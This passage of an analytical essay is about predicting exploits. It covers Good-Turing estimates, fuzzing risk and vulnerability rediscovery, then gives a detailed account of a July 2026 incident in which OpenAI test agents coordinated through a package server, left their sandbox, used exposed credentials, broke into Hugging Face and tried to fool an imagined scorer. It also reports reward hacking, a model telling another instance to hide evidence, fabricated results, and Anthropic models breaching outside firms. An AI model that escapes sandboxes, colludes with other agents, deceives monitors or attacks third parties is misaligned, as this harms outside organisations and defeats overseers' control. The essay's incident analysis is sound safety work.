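It is unclear how much of the rise AI caused. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted research drives most of it, but VulnCheck credits Anthropic, which has one of the best-known programs for finding flaws, with only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total. Bressers may still be right, since many other people search code with AI tools, but the published credits don't show that AI found the majority. Gamblin's explanation fitted the spring better than the autumn, because the monthly count was still below 6,000 at the end of April.

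Even with a correct total, a system administrator would have known very little about what to repair first. In November Microsoft reported 1,093 CVEs, and attackers were already using one of them. Someone who had predicted both numbers exactly would not have known which flaw the attackers were using. FIRST planned to forecast the kinds of flaw as well, by giving expected scores for how an attacker reaches a flaw and what damage it can do. Like the accountant's line about the help desk, these would be forecasts of types, but with numbers.

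### The chance that the next find is new

A designer who says "but not like that" expected an exploit and was surprised by its kind. Statisticians have a way to estimate how likely such a surprise is. In 1953 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. If *n* is the number of finds so far, and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once, then

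chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

If testers at the help desk have logged 200 exploits in trial runs, and 30 kinds of exploit appear only once, the chance that the next exploit will be of a kind they haven't seen is about 30/200, or 15%.

To see why, we can remove one of the 200 finds from the log at random and check whether any of the other 199 is of the same kind. For 30 of the 200 finds, there is no match. If the finds come in no particular order, the removed find can stand in for the next one, so the chance that the next find will be of a new kind is about 30 in 200, or 15%.

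The algebra gives the same answer. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a given find is of kind *i*. The chance that the next find is of a kind missing from the first *n* finds is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in those *n* finds is the sum of *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by *n* gives almost the same sum as before, with the exponent *n* − 1 instead of *n*.

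The testers learn how often to expect a new kind, but not what it will be or how many kinds remain unseen. A 15% chance that the next find is a new kind could come from 150 unseen kinds that each turn up once in 1,000 finds, or from 1,500 that each turn up once in 10,000.

The estimated chance of a surprise also depends on how finely the testers sort the exploits. If they put all 200 into four broad classes, each class will probably contain dozens, and the estimate is zero. If they describe every exploit down to the individual message, no two are alike and the estimate is 100%. So the testers must choose their categories before they count, just as a forecaster must settle on the wording of a prediction.

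### Software testing as a search for species

Marcel Böhme brought this estimate into software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. In Böhme's *STADS* (2018), the survey is a run of a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and monitors its behaviour. Each input corresponds to a caught animal, and the behaviour it triggers corresponds to the animal's species.

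The method is useful even when the fuzzer has found no errors. An error would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input reveals an error can't exceed the chance that it reveals a new behaviour. If 50 behaviours have each appeared exactly once in a million inputs, the chance that the next input exposes an error is at most about 50 in a million, or one in 20,000. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls this the residual risk and describes how to extrapolate it to a longer test.

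With a limit of one in 20,000, an attacker who tries another million inputs might still see something new about 50 times. The limit also covers only errors that the fuzzer could reach and recognise. If the fuzzer varies the contents of a file but never changes the computer's clock, a flaw that appears only on 29 February is outside its search. Similarly, any simulation Layzell was likely to write would have left out the radio waves in his laboratory.

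The estimate assumes that all the finds come from one stable process. An optimizer violates this assumption because, unlike a biologist's traps, it learns which exploits are rewarded. If the help-desk program discovers the loop of automatic replies after the first 200 finds and uses it for the next 1,000, the estimated chance of a new kind falls to 30/1,200, or 2.5%. The estimate falls because the program has stopped trying other exploits, not because it has run out of them, and it will start trying them again when the company blocks automatic replies.

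Many modern fuzzers adapt too, because they keep the inputs that triggered something new and build further inputs from them. Böhme and two co-authors studied this problem in 2021 under the name "adaptive bias". For a training run, it is safest to apply the estimate to samples from a fixed model and to treat the result as out of date once training changes the model.

A stronger searcher causes the same problem even if it never adapts. In Rajan's audit of coding tasks, a newer model broke more than twice as many as an older one, so an estimate based on what the older model found could not have covered what the newer one would find. According to DefectDojo, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, has said that each new round of AI scanning turns up new bugs. Gamblin's May forecast similarly assumed that the people and programs searching for flaws would stay much the same,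 but they changed within months.

### When two people find the same flaw

Thousands of people look for flaws in popular software. If two of them independently find the same flaw within a year, it was within reach of searchers at the time. This conclusion doesn't rely on hindsight, because the second person found the flaw without knowing about the first discovery.

Two studies from 2017 measured how often this happens: *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, and *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris.

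| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | About 200 that a private group had turned into working attacks | More than 4,300 in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL |
| What counts as rediscovery | Someone else made the flaw public | More than one party reported the flaw |
| Rediscovered within a year | About 5.7% | 15% to 20% |

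If these rates stayed constant, other people would find about a quarter of the first group's flaws and more than half of the second group's within five years.

The studies covered different kinds of flaw. A group that builds attacks for its own use has good reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues studied reported flaws in products that many people examine, partly because companies pay them for reports.

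The two studies also observed different events. In the RAND study, Ablon and Bogart could not count a rediscovery if the second group kept it secret. Herr and colleagues could see duplicate reports, but few people report a flaw after the company has fixed it, so a quick repair hides rediscoveries that would have come later. Both rates may therefore underestimate how often other people could have found the same flaws.

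The data come from before language models could search for flaws, so neither rate is safe to apply to 2026. The newer evidence is thin. DefectDojo mentions that a model about 600 times cheaper than Anthropic's Mythos Preview found the same exploit in the FreeBSD operating system. If the cheaper model did so without being told where to look, the exploit was within reach of searchers with a small budget, but being shown the faulty code would have made its task much easier.

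AI tools may make rediscovery more common but each rediscovery less informative. Ten researchers who run the same model on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, but this is closer to one search repeated ten times than to ten independent searches. Attacks that follow a public announcement should not be counted as rediscoveries. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study new patches and work out what the flaw was, which is possible only after someone else has found it.

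### From shared software to a single training environment

A rediscovery rate reflects the combined efforts of everyone searching, so a high rate doesn't mean that the flaw was easy for any one of them to find. If 1,000 people look at a program and each has a one in 5,000 chance of finding a certain flaw within a year, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 18%, which is within the range Herr and colleagues reported. For a team of five people with the same individual odds, the chance is only 0.1%.

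Many training environments have only a team of about that size. The company's engineers write the reward, the program trains on it, and outsiders have neither reason nor means to look for loopholes. If nobody else finds an exploit, that is therefore little evidence that nobody could have found it. Retraining the program doesn't replace outside searchers, because repeated runs show only how easily the optimizer finds an exploit. Public environments such as SWE-bench are more like shared software, because several laboratories can train on them and outsiders such as Rajan can audit them. If two laboratories found the same loophole separately, it would be hard to call it unforeseeable.

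Numerical forecasts carry over only where there are enough cases to count. The help desk has one program and one launch, so the director can't use a yearly total to check whether his confidence was justified. A developer with hundreds of environments is better able to make such forecasts. The developers of Avalon-M1, for instance, could use the 305 fixes from their training run to predict the number in the next run, with an interval. They would have to allow for the possibility that a stronger model finds loopholes its predecessor missed, or that engineers report more of what they see.

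## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators both published long reports on the incident on 26 August. Public warnings about language models that cheat on tests go back to 2024, and OpenAI also had internal records from May and June of agents doing some of what the July agents did, on a smaller scale. We can therefore compare what an outsider could have predicted with what OpenAI could have.

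### The test and the attack

The agents were language models that could run programs. OpenAI gave them tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent has to use a known vulnerability in a piece of software to obtain a secret string called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability.

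In its incident report, OpenAI identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to customers, and an internal research model that it had trained to be very persistent. The research model drove most of the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the outside account of the break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had worked out how to leave one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the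 attack on Hugging Face.

The attackers used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online, along with flaws in the company's software. Between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of its production systems and copied private data and code.

Most of the agents on the message board had tasks they could not solve honestly. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were ones no model had ever solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

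### A scorer that did not exist

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting these flags would have given them a perfect score. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. Much of the work on the board then went into finding ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of finding records of other ExploitGym runs there.

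Strictly speaking, the exploit was the calculated flag, not the break-in, which could not raise the agents' scores any further because OpenAI did not use a scorer that read transcripts. The agents attacked Hugging Face to do better on a metric that existed only in their reasoning.

This makes the attack much harder to predict than the boat's loop in CoastRunners. A reviewer with the task instructions and the real scoring program might have found the calculated flag in a day, but would then have expected the agents to submit it and stop. To predict anything further, the reviewer would have needed to ask what the agents would assume about the scorer after reading the paper.

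OpenAI describes the motive differently. It reports that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", as Fortune (2026) also explained in July. The investigators' version seems more likely to me, since agents that could already calculate every flag had little need for the solutions, and many had concluded that their task had no honest solution. Both versions may be partly true, because OpenAI also reports that on 8 July, before the attack, agents asked on the board for public material about their tasks.

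The investigators' evidence is weaker because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of the analysis. They had far too much text to read themselves. They checked the model's work where they could, but admit they can't rule out that it misled them.

For a month, readers had only the simpler explanation. It made the attack look easy to foresee, because it seemed natural that an agent under pressure to score well would steal the answers. If Wijk and colleagues are right, those readers resembled the misinformed reviewers at the help desk, who called an exploit obvious although it had never happened.

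### Public warnings from 2024 to June 2026

OpenAI's September 2024 system card for its o1 models, a report on their abilities and risks, describes a hacking exercise that had become impossible because the target software failed to start. The model searched the network for the target and found a control service that OpenAI had left reachable by mistake. It used the service to start a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the flag.

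OpenAI called this behaviour "benign", but added that it reflected elements of "instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and access. The card documents a type of exploit in which a model given an impossible task instead takes the flag from the surrounding infrastructure. The 2026 agents began in much the same way, though the card made no forecast about later models.

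METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) made the general prediction that models would find loopholes. METR had caught models from several developers tampering with tests and copying stored answers, and believed this was "a general phenomenon, not isolated to any one model or developer". On one task, OpenAI's o3 model cheated in every attempt.

METR also tried asking o3 not to cheat, with almost no effect. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's figures, in which o3 cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions and in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. METR made only 20 attempts with each wording, so the increase may be due to chance, but a designer who read this had good reason not to rely on instructions. The agents in ExploitGym were also told to use only the intended vulnerability.

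Two other remarks in the 2025 post come closer to what happened in July. On one programming task, o3 often assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, although there were none. The ExploitGym agents also acted on a false belief about how their test worked. METR also warned that if developers penalize the cheating a monitor catches, models may learn to cheat in ways it misses. METR was predicting a type of exploit, deceiving a monitor, and the agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts were of that type, even though the monitor was imaginary.

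METR was much less worried about harm. It called the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)" and thought the situations where it could do serious damage were "rather contrived". This was a fair description of the models of 2025, but anyone who relied on it a year later would have expected spoiled test results rather than an attack on another company.

In the spring of 2026, METR concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that agents inside AI companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge (summarized in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). This forecast anticipated the collective side of the July incident better than any of the documents on reward hacking did. However, it concerned agents escaping supervision, so it gives a designer little help in predicting what agents will do to pass a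 test.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), as quoted by R&D World, mentions "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". On the same day, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR could not reliably measure the model's ability because of the cheating. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

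OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR still found it "a reassuring sign" that the model misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested OpenAI would notice anything worse.

### OpenAI's own records

That same evening, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of OpenAI's package server. It was the latest in a series of incidents that OpenAI describes in its August report.

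| Date in 2026 | What agents did | OpenAI's response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, left notes for one another on the package server; one agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file | None described |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission; used exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face | An internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
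| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package server during an ExploitGym test | Staff followed an alert to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | None until 19 July |

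METR's reassurance did not hold up well. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the day after the takeover, and the responders worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. But they let the test continue, and the agents kept control of the server until 5 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time.

The repair in early July closed particular loopholes, but others of the same type were still possible. Agents could no longer use the flaw that had given them administrator control, but they still had impossible tasks, a shared server and plenty of time. Within about a day of the restart, they had found other ways to communicate and to reach the internet, as one would expect from Arbital's "nearest unblocked strategy" pattern.

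### The four questions

By July, public documents contained accurate general predictions and good descriptions of several exploit types. Readers could learn from them that models would cheat even when the instructions forbade it, leave an impossible task to look for the flag elsewhere, and try to deceive whatever checked their work. None contained a warning that agents might attack an outside organization to improve a score.

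The attack was new in that the agents worked together and targeted an outside company. Earlier reports of reward hacking mostly describe a single model working on its own task, though in a few incidents Sol tried to enlist another instance. In July, hundreds of agents with different tasks divided the work among themselves, and some coordinated the rest.

The general prediction doesn't explain all of this cooperation. It implies that each agent will try to raise its own score, but some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks to get information for the others. They often had little to lose. Agents that had already seen a calculated flag expected the imaginary scorer to fail them anyway, and other agents used this argument to recruit them. One wrote that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and went ahead. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training in which models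 learned to delegate work to one another through an official tool. If so, to predict this, a reviewer would have needed to know how OpenAI had trained the model as well as how it scored the test.

The outside target was less new to OpenAI than to the public, because agents had already used strangers' credentials on Hugging Face in May, though they had not yet broken into Hugging Face's own systems.

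How hard it would have been to predict the specific attack depends on who was predicting. Suppose an experienced security engineer in April 2026 had listed twenty things the agents might do, using only public documents and a description of the test. "Leave the sandbox to look for flags" would probably have been near the top, because o1 had done something similar. "Break into a company that might hold the answers" could have been further down. The engineer would have been very unlikely to list "form a group of 700 to investigate a scorer that doesn't exist".

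On 6 July, an OpenAI engineer with all the company's logs would have needed far less imagination to list what the agents might do after the restart. Agents had already formed a message board, taken over a server, reached the internet and used Hugging Face credentials that didn't belong to them. A competent list would have included all of this, and the engineer would only have had to add that the agents might go from misusing Hugging Face accounts to attacking Hugging Face itself.

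Anyone making this estimate today already knows about the attack, so hindsight bias probably makes the engineer's task look easier than it was. He would also have had to find the relevant entries. OpenAI assembled the full history only after the attack, using AI models to search millions of training and test records for such behaviour. It could have run such a search in June but would have needed a reason to look.

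Nobody could reasonably have predicted the particular flaws that the agents used at Hugging Face, since Hugging Face itself didn't know about some of them. The designers didn't need that level of detail, as with the wiring of Layzell's radio. On 20 July OpenAI cut its test environments off from the package server and initially blocked all their outbound traffic. If it had done this on 5 July, the attack would probably have failed, whatever flaws Hugging Face had.

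No published document shows that anyone predicted this particular attack. OpenAI may have done so in an internal risk assessment, but it has not released one. The sandbox is some evidence of foresight, because OpenAI designed its controls to prevent unauthorized outside connections. Layzell similarly set a frequency limit to exclude mains hum. In both cases, the designers had thought of one exploit of the right type and protected against it.

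### Was it a rare coincidence?

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. In the same report, it calls reward hacking a long-standing problem and links to its own post about the CoastRunners boat. OpenAI is more or less saying that it knew models would cheat but did not expect this particular form of cheating.

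"Unexpected" probably describes what OpenAI's staff thought accurately, and nothing in the record contradicts it. "Rare" is harder to defend, given the three ingredients: OpenAI had deliberately trained persistence into its research model, more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

The size of the test made the combination likely. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents were spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had a task that no model had ever solved. If each of those had a 1 in 1,000 chance of thinking to leave a message for other agents, we would expect four or five to think of it, and the chance that none would is about 1%.

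Agents had the idea of a message board more than once. The agent that created the main board on the night of 8 July didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. As with a software flaw that two people find separately, this suggests that the idea was fairly easy to find. But the two discoveries were not fully independent, because OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first boards were in use, and some of that training had rewarded agents for improvised communication.

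Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, reporting that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Missing a sign and failing to act on one are separate failings. OpenAI appears to have missed the misuse of Hugging Face credentials in May, which it says it found in its later investigation. It noticed the takeover of its server but did not draw the right conclusion.

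The 27 June alert about network scanning probably looks clearer now than it did then, because a test of hacking ability produces a lot of activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts staff had received that month or how many had been harmless, so we can't judge their decision to let the test continue. Ambiguity is a much weaker excuse for 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken control of a server that many other tests relied on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

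Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to investigate its safeguards or how the behaviour had developed in training, and they do not say whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. They say the test contributed to the behaviour, because impossible tasks lead agents to search widely for ways to cheat and work on existing software leads them to the package server. Before their report appeared, METR had called for investigations of root causes, including, according to The Decoder, whether the behaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly. OpenAI's own review partly answers this question. It found that cheating and probing of the surrounding infrastructure had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. This looks more like a trend that nobody was measuring than a sudden change.

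The strongest criticism of OpenAI is that it monitored its research tests too little, when the general prediction that models would cheat was enough to justify monitoring them, without anyone having to guess how. By July 2026, OpenAI was using models to read other models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but mainly on its internal coding agents and less on research tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is easy to make after studying the incident, but METR had tested a simple monitor of this kind with OpenAI in 2025, on 2,752 earlier requests to o3, and found that it correctly identified reasoning about cheating.

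### The same failure at another laboratory

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured security tests, in incidents going back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

When models from two laboratories behave in the same way, it is less likely that either case was a freak accident. The similarity shows that current models can easily fail in this way, but it is weaker evidence that people could have named the failure in advance. The laboratories test for similar skills with similar methods, and their engineers read the same papers. If they all assume that a sandbox will contain whatever happens inside it, they will all make the same mistake. The number of laboratories that make it then reflects how widely people share the assumption, not how hard it would have been to question.

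The causes also differed somewhat. Anthropic attributed its incidents to tests it had set up wrongly, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through controls that were supposed to hold. A reviewer who checked every configuration might have prevented the first kind of incident but missed the second.

The dates matter more than the number of laboratories. Anthropic's earliest incident happened about three months before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned of it more than two weeks after the attack. If Anthropic had detected and published it in April, an attack on an outside organization would have been a known type of incident by the time OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and the engineer with only public documents could have put it near the top of his list. OpenAI's agents had also been misusing Hugging Face credentials since May, and Hugging Face could have used that warning. Each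 laboratory had unpublished evidence that would have made the other's incident easier to foresee.
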